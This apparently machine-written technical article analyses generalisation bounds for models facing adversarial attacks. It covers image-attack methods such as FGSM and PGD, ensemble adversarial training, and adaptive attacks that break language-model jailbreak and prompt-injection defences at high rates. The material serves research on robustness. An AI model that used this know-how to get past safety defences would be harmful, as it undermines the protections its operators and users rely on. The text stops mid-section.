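# Adversarial generalisation bounds when the attack distribution depends on the model

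## What a generalisation bound assumes, and how an attacker can break the assumption

In statistical learning theory, a generalisation bound is an inequality that limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis developed the first general tools for proving such bounds around 1970. The standard results since then assume that the new data come from the same source as the training data.

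An attacker can make that premise false. For example, a spammer can study a spam filter, or a copy of it, and then write a message that it misclassifies. The filter's inputs now depend on the filter, and they change again if its owner retrains it. Since 2018 theorists have been working out what a bound can still guarantee, which depends on what the attacker knows and is allowed to do.

### The standard theorem

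Suppose that examples (x, y), each an input with its correct label, come independently from an unknown distribution D, the data distribution. A model f gives the answer f(x), and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) between 0 and some constant C scores it. In classification the usual loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk of f is its expected loss on a fresh example:

R(f) = E ℓ(f(x), y)

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows D. A learner can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a sample S of n examples:

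R_n(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

The generalisation gap is the difference, R(f) − R_n(f).

*User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) bounds the gap for a model fixed before anyone looks at the sample. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, a classical result about averages of independent bounded quantities, to show that the gap is at most C sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. A trained model isn't fixed in advance, because training searches a hypothesis class, the set of functions the learner may choose from (all weight settings of one architecture, say), and picks one that did well on this particular sample, partly by luck. If the class has M members, one can add up their M chances of failure, and ln(1/δ) becomes ln(M/δ). For an infinite class that sum is useless, and one needs another measure of the class's size.

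The oldest such measure is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no classifiers can label in every possible way. Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*, works through several cases. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2: an interval can pick out any subset of two points, but it cannot take in the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. Linear classifiers on d inputs have VC dimension d + 1. Sine waves of adjustable frequency have infinite VC dimension, although they have a single parameter. With VC dimension d and n ≥ d examples, the gap is at most

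sqrt(2d ln(e·n/d)/n) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For a linear classifier on 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the bound is about 0.38 at 95% confidence, which is a weak guarantee. Once d reaches n, the class may be able to fit any labelling of the sample. The bound then exceeds 1, and theorists call it vacuous because every error rate satisfies it.

Rademacher complexity looks at the sample in hand instead of the worst possible set of points. Toss a coin for each example to get a sign σ_i, plus or minus one. Find the function in the class whose values line up best with the signs, and average over the tosses:

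Rad_S(H) = E_σ sup_h (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i, y_i)

*Rademacher Bounds* (Blum, 2022) explains this simply for classifiers. When random labels replace the true ones, any reduction in error below one half is pure overfitting. Twice the largest reduction the class can achieve, plus a small term, limits the overfitting on the true labels.

The standard theorem uses the complexity of the class of losses, L, which contains one function ℓ(f(x), y) for each f. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, state it in the following form and credit it to Bartlett and Mendelson. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in the hypothesis class satisfies

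R(f) ≤ R_n(f) + 2 Rad_S(L) + 3C sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The inequality holds for every f at once, a property called uniform convergence. It therefore covers the trained model, whatever algorithm produced it.

The proof shows where the distribution has to stay fixed. Changing one example moves the largest gap over the class by at most C/n, so the gap stays close to its average over samples. To bound that average, the proof replaces the unknown risk with the average loss on a ghost sample, a second sample of n examples from D that exists only in the proof. Each real example is then paired with a ghost example, and a coin toss determines whether they are swapped. Both come from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and the coin tosses become the random signs in Rad_S. The factor 2 comes from having two samples.

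The symmetrisation argument fails if new inputs come from a distribution D_f that changes with the model f. A ghost sample drawn for one model has the wrong distribution for another. Swapping a clean training example with an attacked one also changes the joint distribution of the two samples, which the argument requires to stay the same.

PAC-Bayes bounds account for training differently but make the same assumption. The learner fixes a probability distribution π over models before seeing the data, and training produces another distribution, ρ, from which the learner draws the model. As Alquier explains, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of ρ from π replaces the term ln M. This divergence is the average under ρ of ln(ρ/π), and it is zero if training changed nothing. (If π is uniform over M models and ρ puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is ln M again.) PAC-Bayes bounds can be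 tight enough to use for large networks, where VC and Rademacher bounds are typically vacuous. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certified language models that they had fine-tuned to judge whether a chatbot's output is safe. Their π favours models with short descriptions, so the divergence, measured in bits, is roughly the length of the compressed fine-tuning update. In one configuration of an 8-billion-parameter model they cut that length from 576 bits to 80. Their certificates hold only while the chatbot and the distribution of prompts stay the same. The sample may include adversarial prompts if deployment has the same mix, but any change to the mix requires a new certificate.

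### What the attacker knows

A white-box attack is one made with full knowledge of the trained weights. The attacker starts from a clean input and looks for a damaging version of it within a perturbation set, such as all images that differ from the original by at most ε in each pixel. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which way to push each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), due to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one full step in that direction:

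x + ε sign(∇_x ℓ(f(x), y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputes the gradient after each, and moves the input back into the perturbation set whenever a step takes it outside. A single step finds the worst input for logistic regression but generally not for a deep network, because the network's loss surface is curved between the clean input and the edge of the set.

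Attackers with less knowledge produce inputs that follow the model less closely. It helps to separate three levels.

An attacker who knows nothing about the model can only apply a fixed treatment, such as blurring every image or reusing tricks that worked on an unrelated system. The attack distribution then differs from the data distribution, but it does not change with the model's weights. If the learner can train on a sample from the attack distribution, the standard theorem applies without modification.

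An attacker who knows the architecture, and perhaps the training data, can train a stand-in model and attack that. The resulting inputs depend on the hypothesis class and on what training usually produces, but not on the target's particular weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) measured how much not having the weights matters on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour images, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Their hardened network classified 46% of images correctly under the strongest white-box attacks and 64% under black-box and transfer attacks, in which the attacker has no direct access to the network.

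Most of the theory addresses a white-box attacker, who knows the trained weights and can tailor every input to them. An attacker who only sends queries and reads the answers never sees the weights, but the inputs the search finds still depend on them. For the purposes of a proof, this attacker therefore belongs in the same category as the white-box attacker.

### Moving the attack into the loss

Suppose that for each model f the attacker turns a clean example (x, y) into the input A_f(x, y). The adversarial risk, the expected loss after the attack, is

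R_adv(f) = E ℓ(f(A_f(x, y)), y)

One way to read this formula is to treat the attacked examples as draws from a new distribution. Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) do this in *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* and prove that the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk under the new distribution. Because that distribution depends on the model, they conclude that traditional theory does not apply directly, and they consider the worst distribution within a certain distance of D instead.

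The other reading leaves the distribution alone and changes the loss. Define

g_f(x, y) = ℓ(f(A_f(x, y)), y)

Once f is given, g_f is an ordinary function of the clean example, with values between 0 and C. It may be an awkward function, with an entire optimisation procedure inside it, but the theorem never asked for a simple one. And the clean examples still come from D. So the standard theorem applies to the class G of all the functions g_f:

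R_adv(f) ≤ (1/n) Σ g_f(x_i, y_i) + 2 Rad_S(G) + 3C sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The ghost sample in the proof now consists of clean examples, so swapping them with the training examples is valid again. Most of the theory depends on this step. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, take it in a one-line corollary for an attacker who always finds the worst perturbation. *Adversarial generalization of unfolding (model-based) networks* (2025) uses the same step for FGSM, whose perturbation depends on the weights. If the attack is random, as PGD is when it starts from a random point, we can attach a random seed to each clean example and use the same argument.

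To compute the sum on the right, the learner must attack every training example again for each model it considers. The attack's dependence on the model is now part of Rad_S(G), which is hard to bound for deep networks. The usual calculation goes through the network layer by layer on fixed inputs, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the worst input for the full network generally differs from the worst input for the part below its last layer.

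The new term can be large in practice. Yin and colleagues cite a CIFAR10 network that, after training against PGD, classified about 96% of attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images. With 50,000 training images, the last term of the bound is below 0.02. Unless the sample was very unusual, the complexity of that loss class must therefore be at least about 0.23 to account for the gap of 0.49.

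### A worked example

Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, with label 1 when x ≥ 0.5 and label 0 otherwise. The classifier f_t outputs 1 when x ≥ t. The attacker may move a point by 0.1 in either direction, and does so only when the move makes a correct prediction wrong.

Against f_0.5, the attacker can move points between 0.4 and 0.5 above the threshold and points between 0.5 and 0.6 below it. It cannot move any other points across the threshold, so the adversarial error is 0.20, although f_0.5 makes no mistakes on clean data.

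Written as a loss on clean examples, the attack on f_t gives a point with label 1 a loss of 1 if x < t + 0.1, and a point with label 0 a loss of 1 if x ≥ t − 0.1. As t rises, the loss on each example switches exactly once, so the class G produces at most n + 1 patterns of losses on n examples. By Massart's lemma, which Mohri proves, the complexity of G is at most sqrt(2 ln(n + 1)/n), or about 0.043 for 10,000 examples. The theorem then implies, with 95% confidence, that the adversarial risk of every threshold is at most 0.127 above its average attacked loss on the sample. Without an attacker the count is also n + 1, so the attack does not loosen the bound for this class.

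Now suppose the learner saves effort by attacking f_0.5 once, storing the attacked points with their original labels, and using them to evaluate other thresholds.

| Classifier | Error on clean points | Error on points stored against f_0.5 | Error under a fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| f_0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| f_0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| f_0.6 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| f_0.7 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

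On the stored points, f_0.6 has an error of 0.10. The points that the attacker pushed up from below 0.5 stop short of 0.6, so f_0.6 classifies them correctly. It misclassifies the points that began between 0.5 and 0.6, as it would without an attack. A fresh attack on f_0.6 also reaches the points from 0.6 to 0.7 and brings the error back to 0.20. A learner who relied on the stored points would prefer f_0.6 to f_0.5 and expect an error of 0.10, but no threshold in the class has an adversarial error below 0.20.

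The standard theorem still holds for the stored points. A large enough sample of them accurately estimates how f_0.6 performs on the distribution they come from, but f_0.6 will face a different distribution. Its score on the stored points even depends on choices by the attacker that made no difference against f_0.5. If the attacker had moved every point 0.1 towards the threshold, whether or not the move achieved anything, f_0.6 would have scored 0.20 on the stored points.

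Real networks behave in a similar way. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM to attack a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. It misclassified only 40.9% of images made against a second network, which they had trained to resist the attack. The second network, however, did slightly worse on reused images, misclassifying 19.6% of those made against the first network and 17.9% of those made against itself. This can happen because FGSM is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. A fresh attack that did would always be at least as strong as a reused one, since it could have chosen the same input.

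### Other ways the rewriting fails

If the learner does not know the attacker's rule, the function g_f still exists, but the learner cannot evaluate it on the training examples and so cannot compute the training average that the bound needs. The usual remedy is to assume the worst perturbation in a stated set. This covers every rule that stays inside the set and leads to adversarial Rademacher complexity.

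It also fails when the attacker changes something other than individual inputs. If a model errs on 1% of its inputs, an attacker can find a few of those and send them repeatedly, unaltered, which raises the error rate to 100%. A loss that pairs each clean example with a slightly altered version of itself doesn't measure this. The correct label can also change. A loan applicant who learns how the bank scores applications and pays off a debt has changed the input and may have changed the correct label too, so the old label may be the wrong one to compare with the model's output. Theories of strategic and performative learning deal with such cases.

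The remaining failure occurs when someone tunes attacks on the test set. To explain it, we first need to explain what a test set can establish.

### What a held-out test proves

Train a model, freeze it, draw 10,000 fresh examples, run one attack procedure against the model on each of them, and count the errors. Here Hoeffding's inequality is enough. Nobody has used these examples to choose the model or the attack, so there is no search to pay for and no complexity term. Applying the inequality once in each direction, with a 2.5% chance of failure each time, puts the true error rate within

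sqrt(ln(2/0.05)/20,000) ≈ 0.014

of the measured one, with 95% confidence. A measured rate of 20% thus means a true rate between 18.6% and 21.4%. The number of weights does not enter, and neither does the attacker's knowledge of them. The attack may be a program that nobody understands, provided that the tester can run it.

This bound is much tighter than any uniform bound for a large network, and it is often the better choice for a single deployment decision. But it uses up labelled data and covers only one model, so a retrained model needs a new test with the attack run again. Lamb and colleagues add that a bound of this type depends only on the held-out error and the sample size, so it gives little insight into why one model generalises better than another.

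The calculation no longer holds if the tester tries 1,000 settings of the attack on the same 10,000 examples and reports the most damaging one, because part of that setting's success is luck with those examples. If the settings were fixed beforehand, the union bound corrects for this by widening the margin from 0.014 to only 0.023. This correction doesn't work for an attacker who optimises a single perturbation pattern directly on the test images, because there is no list of settings to count. Measuring that pattern again on new images gives an unbiased estimate. A defender who picks the best of many trained models by their test scores makes the same mistake in the opposite direction, so the reported error is too low.

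But a test against one attack procedure gives no guarantee against a stronger one, however many examples it uses. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as designed for speed rather than for finding the best perturbation, and notes that taking several small steps gave better results. PGD is a stronger attack. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that other gradient methods will not do much better, but they concede that isolated, far more damaging inputs may exist. In the threshold example, an attacker who only moves points upwards achieves an error of 0.10 against f_0.5. A test on 10,000 fresh points would confirm that figure to within 0.014, but an attacker who also moves points downwards achieves 0.20.

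## Attacks collected before training: the ensemble adversarial training bound

A defender can prepare for attacks by collecting some in advance and training on them. The theory is simplest when those attacks target other models that are already trained, because the attacks then stay the same while the defender's model changes. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to image classifiers and gave a generalisation bound for it. The bound is now mostly of historical interest. Stronger attacks defeated the 2017 models within three years, and researchers who adapt their attacks to each defence have since broken dozens of other defences.

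### Why the attacks came from other models

Ordinary adversarial training attacks the current version of the model at every training step. To limit the computation this takes on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, Kurakin and colleagues used a single-step attack similar to FGSM. Tramèr and colleagues found that training against a single-step attack can reach a low loss in two very different ways. The model can become robust to every small perturbation, or its loss surface can become so curved around each image that one gradient step no longer leads to a damaging input.

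Their measurements pointed to the second solution. On an ordinary Inception v3 network, the single step reached on average 19% of the loss that a longer search found, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of test images attacked with its own gradients and 36.3% of images made against a different, undefended network. So an attacker without the weights did better than one who had them, which suggests that training weakened the attack more than it protected the model. A slightly modified single-step attack that used the weights raised the error to 64.8%.

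Attacks on frozen models avoid this problem because they don't depend on the weights being trained. In the ImageNet experiments, half of each training batch consisted of attacked images. For each batch, Tramèr and colleagues randomly chose which model to attack from the one being trained and two or three frozen networks.

### The theorem and its discrepancy term

Let A_1 to A_k be the attack distributions used in training. To draw an example from A_i, take a clean example (x, y) from the data distribution, attack x using the i-th frozen model, and keep the label y. The learner has N such examples, N/k from each distribution. A future attacker produces examples from another distribution, A*. Write R(f; A) for the expected loss of f on A, and R_N(f) for its average loss on the attacked training examples. The theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in the hypothesis class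 H satisfies

|R_N(f) − R(f; A*)| ≤ disc(A_train, A*) + 2 Rad_N(H) + O(sqrt(ln(1/δ)/N))

The last two terms are the familiar ones and vanish as N grows. The first comes from domain adaptation, the theory of models that learn from one source of data and then work on another. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the discrepancy distance. For classifiers, it is the largest change in how often two models in the class agree:

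disc(A, A*) = sup over f, g in H of |P_A(f(x) = g(x)) − P_A*(f(x) = g(x))|

The term in the theorem is the average of disc(A_i, A*) over the k training attacks.

More familiar distances between distributions would be too strict. Two attacks whose images differ imperceptibly may have no image in common, which puts them as far apart as possible in the l1 distance, even if every model in the class treats them alike. Discrepancy counts only the differences that models in the class can detect. Mansour and colleagues show how to estimate it from unlabelled samples of the two distributions, with an error that shrinks as the samples grow. Someone adapting a speech recogniser to a new accent can get these samples by recording new speakers, but a defender cannot sample attacks that nobody has invented yet.

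The proof idea takes two steps. Since each A_i is fixed, we can pair every training example with a ghost example from the same A_i, and the swapping argument works as before. With high probability, R_N(f) is therefore close to the mean of R(f; A_1), …, R(f; A_k) for every f at once. The triangle inequality then limits the distance from this mean to R(f; A*) by the average over i of

d(A_i, A*) = sup over f in H of |R(f; A_i) − R(f; A*)|

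Zhang, Zhang and Ye (2013), in *Generalization Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, call d the integral probability metric and include it in the symmetrisation step. Tramèr and colleagues present their theorem as a corollary of this work, with disc in place of d.

That replacement needs an assumption that the theorem leaves out. Discrepancy doesn't depend on labels. If the class contains only one classifier, the discrepancy is zero because the classifier always agrees with itself. The inequality is then false if that classifier makes no errors on the training attacks but errs on every future one. The inequality holds if some model g in the class labels every attacked input correctly, under both the old attacks and the new one, because every error by f is then a disagreement with g. This is a strong assumption, and it fails in the threshold example, where no threshold classifies all the attacked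 points correctly.

Mansour and colleagues do without the assumption by adding terms. Let g be the best model in the class for a training attack A, and g* the best for A*. By the triangle inequality,

R(f; A*) ≤ P_A(f ≠ g) + disc(A, A*) + P_A*(g ≠ g*) + R(g*; A*)

The last term is the lowest error any model in the class can achieve against the new attack. The term before it measures how often the best model for the old attack disagrees with the best model for the new attack.

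Using d avoids these extra terms, but *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes the resulting bound as "quite uninformative in practice", because estimating d requires labelled examples from the new distribution. Labels are less of a problem here, since an attacked image keeps the label of the clean one, but the defender still can't estimate d without a sample from A*.

The theorem also covers only part of the training procedure. For simplicity, Tramèr and colleagues leave out clean images and attacks on the model being trained, and say that the result extends easily to both. It does extend easily to clean images, because they come from one more fixed distribution. But the distribution of attacks on the model being trained changes with the model's weights, so the first step of the proof does not apply to these attacks as it stands.

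### When the future attack depends on the model

Only the first step of this proof is probabilistic, and A* appears only in the second. The bound with d therefore holds simultaneously for every A*, including one that an attacker designs after studying the trained weights. Against such an attacker, however, d can be so large that the bound is useless.

For any trained model f, d(A_i, A*) is at least R(f; A*) − R(f; A_i). Suppose f makes no errors on the training attacks, but the attacker makes it err on every example. The difference is then 1, which is the whole range of the loss. A different distance would not help, because any term that makes the inequality true for f must be at least as large as the increase in f's error.

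For example, suppose the label is +1 or −1, and a clean input has ten features, all equal to the label. The attacker can reverse one feature. The class contains ten classifiers, and classifier j outputs feature j. The defender collects attacks against classifiers 1 to 8 and trains on 10,000 examples, 1,250 of each attack. Classifiers 9 and 10 make no errors on these examples, so the learner picks one of them, say 9. The attacker then reverses feature 9, which raises the error from 0 to 1.

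The ordinary part of the bound is below 0.09 at 95% confidence because the class has only ten members. But d is 1 for each of the eight training attacks. The discrepancy is also 1, since classifiers 9 and 10 always agree under the old attacks and never agree under the new one. Tramèr and colleagues interpret a small discrepancy as meaning that the models in the class rank similarly by robustness under old and new attacks. Here, classifiers 9 and 10 rank equally under the old attacks but are completely separated under the new one.

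Adding an eleventh classifier that takes a majority vote of the ten features gives the class a model that is right under every attack that reverses one feature. Its training loss is zero, the same as classifier 9's, so training on the collected attacks does not favour it over classifier 9. Its bound is also as bad as classifier 9's, because the supremum in d is over the whole class, including classifier 9. The theorem therefore cannot certify a robust model if the class also contains fragile models that fit the same training attacks.

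Collecting more attacks improves the learned classifier more than it tightens the bound. With attacks on all ten single-feature classifiers, only the majority vote has zero training loss. But if the future attack reverses feature 9 again, the average discrepancy is still 0.9, because the other nine training attacks differ from it as much as before.

### The ImageNet results and what happened later

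Tramèr and colleagues tested their networks on 10,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by up to 16/256 of the brightness range. The last column of the table gives the result for the most damaging of 20 attacks made against networks that played no part in training.

| Network and training | Error on clean images | Error under single-step attack with the weights | Worst error under transferred attacks |
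|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble (three frozen networks) | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble (two frozen networks) | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble adversarial training clearly helped against transferred attacks, even those from networks it had not used. The theorem would predict this transfer of robustness if the discrepancy between the attacks were small. Ensemble training gave no comparable protection against attackers who had the model's weights and used anything better than a plain single-step attack. These attackers succeeded about as often as they did against ordinary adversarial training.

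The benefit varied with the architecture on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Training with three frozen models cut one architecture's worst error under transferred attacks from 29.3% to 14.5%. For another architecture, training with a single frozen model raised the worst error from 32.5% to 38.6%, and training with three lowered it only to 29.8%.

The Inception ResNet model came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial examples, with an average accuracy of 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then released it publicly so that other entrants could attack it knowing its weights. The winner of the final round, which used a different technique, also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. A defence built on the released model had the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%.

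In a later revision of *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues report that stronger transferred attacks by Wu and colleagues (2020), which did not need the trained weights, raised the error of every model in the table to at least 78%. If we take 27.0% as an estimate of the best model's error on attacks like those in its training data, d between the old and new attacks must be at least 0.51, which makes the bound of little use even against an attacker who doesn't know the weights.

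### Defences against attackers who adapt

The theorem is informative only if future attacks resemble the collected ones, and researchers have tested this for many defences by attacking them again. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model, which here means that the attacker chooses A* last.

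Early defences performed poorly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial images. It also reports that Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences accepted at a leading 2018 conference worked by making gradients uninformative, and circumvented all seven.

Few early defenders tried adaptive attacks on their own work, which may have contributed to their defences' failures. By 2020 nearly all defenders did, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen of the recent image defences they examined. Their attack reduced one CIFAR10 network's accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16% for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. A detector that supposedly caught 71.4% of attacks under the same limit caught none.

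The researchers chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different strategies, so the sample was not random, and some of the defences lost only part of their accuracy. Still, no single attack strategy would have sufficed for all thirteen, which makes it harder to write down a list A_1 to A_k that represents what attackers will do.

The same pattern appeared in language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden output, and prompt injections, in which text from a third party tries to redirect the model. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

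Three of these defences train on collected attacks, much as ensemble adversarial training does. Against one of them, MetaSecAlign, fixed attacks from a standard benchmark succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. If the benchmark attacks fairly represent the training attacks, d is at least 0.94. Against the other two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, adaptive attacks succeeded in every case Nasr and colleagues tested.

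Two defences that rely on special prompts instead of training did no better. Their failure rates rose from as low as 1% under fixed attacks to over 95% under adaptive ones. Against another defence, MELON, attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the method and 95% of the time with full knowledge, which suggests that most of their success came from a determined search.

These figures describe attackers with large amounts of compute. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. Many real attackers reuse prompts they have found online, and a defence trained on such prompts may do well against them. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors, for instance, are useful against unsophisticated attacks. The discrepancy bound also suits this situation, provided the attackers keep reusing the same material.

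For image models, Nasr and colleagues conclude that only training which searches for new attacks in every round has given meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack that the search covers. A change of threat model can still undo much of the gain. Mądry and colleagues had trained an MNIST network in this way, and in 2017 Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 65% by rotating the digits by 20 degrees and then attacking them. Without the attack, its accuracy on rotated digits was above 95%.

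### Language models have no agreed perturbation set

Theories of worst-case attacks on images start from a perturbation set. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the discrepancy bound doesn't need one, because A* may contain any inputs. This would make the bound attractive for language models if future attacks resembled past ones.

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers have not agreed on a perturbation set for prompts. Any text might lead a model to break a safety rule, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything. Some prompts produce harmful text without revealing a real weakness, such as a request to repeat a harmful passage the user supplied. Researchers have no common standard for excluding such prompts.

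The worst-case loss is of little use without a perturbation set. For images, each clean example has its own set of nearby images, so the worst-case loss varies between examples, and the adversarial risk is the average of these losses. If an attacker may replace a prompt with any other text, the original prompt no longer limits the attack. The worst-case loss is then 1 for every prompt if any text produces a violation and 0 for every prompt otherwise, so a sample of clean prompts cannot help to estimate it.

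The loss is also uncertain, because whether an answer is harmful is partly a matter of judgement, and the language models that researchers use as judges make mistakes and can be attacked too. Rando and colleagues mention a more hopeful view that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain behaviour in every context rather than pick the right class in each. But they recommend working on narrow, formally defined problems first, and note that even robustness to small pixel changes remains unsolved after a decade.

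The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes this gap in the research agenda of its Alignment Project. AISI's *Learning Theory* lists questions for which the institute knows of no prior work. One is whether anyone can give "a PAC-Bayes or compressive bound on remaining jailbreak probability". Another is how much extra data, or how large a change to the weights, would provably rule out a harmful prompt discovered after deployment.

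A bound on jailbreak probability has to specify the distribution of attempts. Lamb and colleagues' certificates for safety judges show that PAC-Bayes bounds can be tight when the distribution of prompts is fixed. If attackers write their prompts after studying the model, the relevant distribution is A*, which a sample of earlier jailbreaks does not determine.

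## Attackers who know the architecture but not the trained weights

An attacker can often find out what kind of model a company uses, for instance from a technical report, without getting the trained weights or access to the running system. *Adversarial Example Games* (Bose, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) calls this a no-box attacker. The attacker knows a hypothesis class H that contains the target model, has data similar to the target's training data, and can train models from H, but cannot query the target. H may contain every network of one design, or fewer models if the attacker also knows how the company trains them. *SoK* (2024), which classifies attackers by their knowledge, gives "transferable" as another name for this setting, since an attack made on one model has to transfer to another.

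The attacker can use H to choose an input distribution Q_H before the target's weights exist, so Q_H does not depend on them.

### The standard theorem with a new distribution

Suppose the learner has n independent labelled examples from Q_H. The standard theorem then applies with Q_H in place of the data distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in H satisfies

R(f; Q_H) ≤ R_n(f) + 2 Rad_S(L) + 3C sqrt(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

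where the average loss and the complexity are both measured on the sample from Q_H. This derivation is elementary. The theorem allows any distribution that stays fixed while the learner searches the class, and it doesn't matter that someone chose the distribution to cause trouble.

The attacker has to fix Q_H before the learner draws the sample. If the attack were tuned on the learner's clean examples, it might work unusually well on them, so the learner would need fresh examples.

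There appears to be no published Rademacher bound of exactly this form, probably because deriving it takes only one substitution. The closest result concerns model extraction, in which an attacker queries a model to train a copy of it. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker a separate query distribution, but its Rademacher bound assumes that this distribution equals the defender's data distribution. For attackers who generate synthetic queries, it adds a term proportional to the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which measures how far probability must move to turn one into the other. *Online Learning* (2011) treats a more general problem, in which a constrained adversary can change the distribution from one example to the next. Its measure of complexity reduces to ordinary Rademacher complexity when the examples are independent draws from one distribution,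 as they are here.

### How the attacker can loosen the bound

The attacker still influences the complexity term, because Rad_S depends on the inputs in the sample. Linear functions w·x with weight norm at most W show how. For given signs σ_i, the best choice of w points along the signed sum of the inputs, so the supremum is (W/n)‖Σ σ_i x_i‖. When we average the squared length of this sum over the signs, the cross terms cancel, and we get

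Rad_S ≤ (W/n) sqrt(Σ ‖x_i‖²) ≤ W max‖x_i‖/√n

With W = 1, inputs of norm 10 and 10,000 examples, the term is at most 0.10, or at most 0.20 if the attacker doubles the norms. The term itself increases, as well as its upper bound, because Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) prove in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets* that the complexity is at least 1/√2 times the middle expression. It therefore lies between 0.07 and 0.10 when all inputs have norm 10, and between 0.14 and 0.20 when all have norm 20.

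These figures measure the complexity of the scores w·x. To bound the error rate, Awasthi and colleagues count an example as a training error unless y(w·x) exceeds a margin ρ, and they multiply the complexity by 2/ρ. With ρ = 1 and 95% confidence, the error rate against Q_H exceeds the training error rate by at most 0.24 for inputs of norm 10 and 0.44 for inputs of norm 20.

To loosen the bound, the attacker must make the inputs longer without increasing the margins, for example by adding a large component in a direction that carries no information about the label. Scaling every input by two doesn't help because it also doubles the margins, so the learner can double ρ and recover the original bound.

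Limiting the attack also limits how much it can increase the complexity term. If the attacker can change each of 784 pixels by at most 0.3, an input's Euclidean norm can grow by at most 0.3 × √784 = 8.4. For inputs with norm 10 before the attack, the complexity term then stays below 0.19.

In some bounds, the attacker cannot affect the complexity term. The VC bound for linear classifiers depends only on the number of inputs and examples, so the value of 0.38 for 784 inputs and 60,000 examples also holds for Q_H. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) gives a similar upper bound for neural networks under the 0–1 loss. For any distribution, the complexity is at most on the order of width times depth divided by √n, up to factors that do not depend on the attacker. For a network of width 100 and depth 10, this ratio stays above 1 until n passes a million,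 so the bound is of little use for large networks.

### Several architectures

A company may try K architectures and keep the best. Suppose each has its own class and its own attack distribution, all chosen in advance. We can apply the theorem to each with a failure probability of δ/K and add up the failures. Awasthi and colleagues also state the theorem with the complexity averaged over samples, in which case the last term is sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) for losses between 0 and 1. The union bound replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(K/δ), which adds at most

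sqrt(ln K/(2n))

For 100 architectures and 10,000 examples this is 0.015, but the actual increase at 95% confidence is 0.007. If we instead use the complexity measured on the sample, the last term has a factor of 3, so the increase can be up to three times as large.

The K samples don't have to be independent, so the company can attack the same 10,000 clean examples in 100 ways. But the list of architectures must be complete before anyone looks at the results, so the bound doesn't cover an architecture that an engineer designs after studying the first hundred.

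All of this requires samples from Q_H. If the learner has only clean data, or attacks made for a different class, the bound must again include the discrepancy term from the previous section to account for the difference between the training distribution and Q_H.

### The loss that an attacker can force

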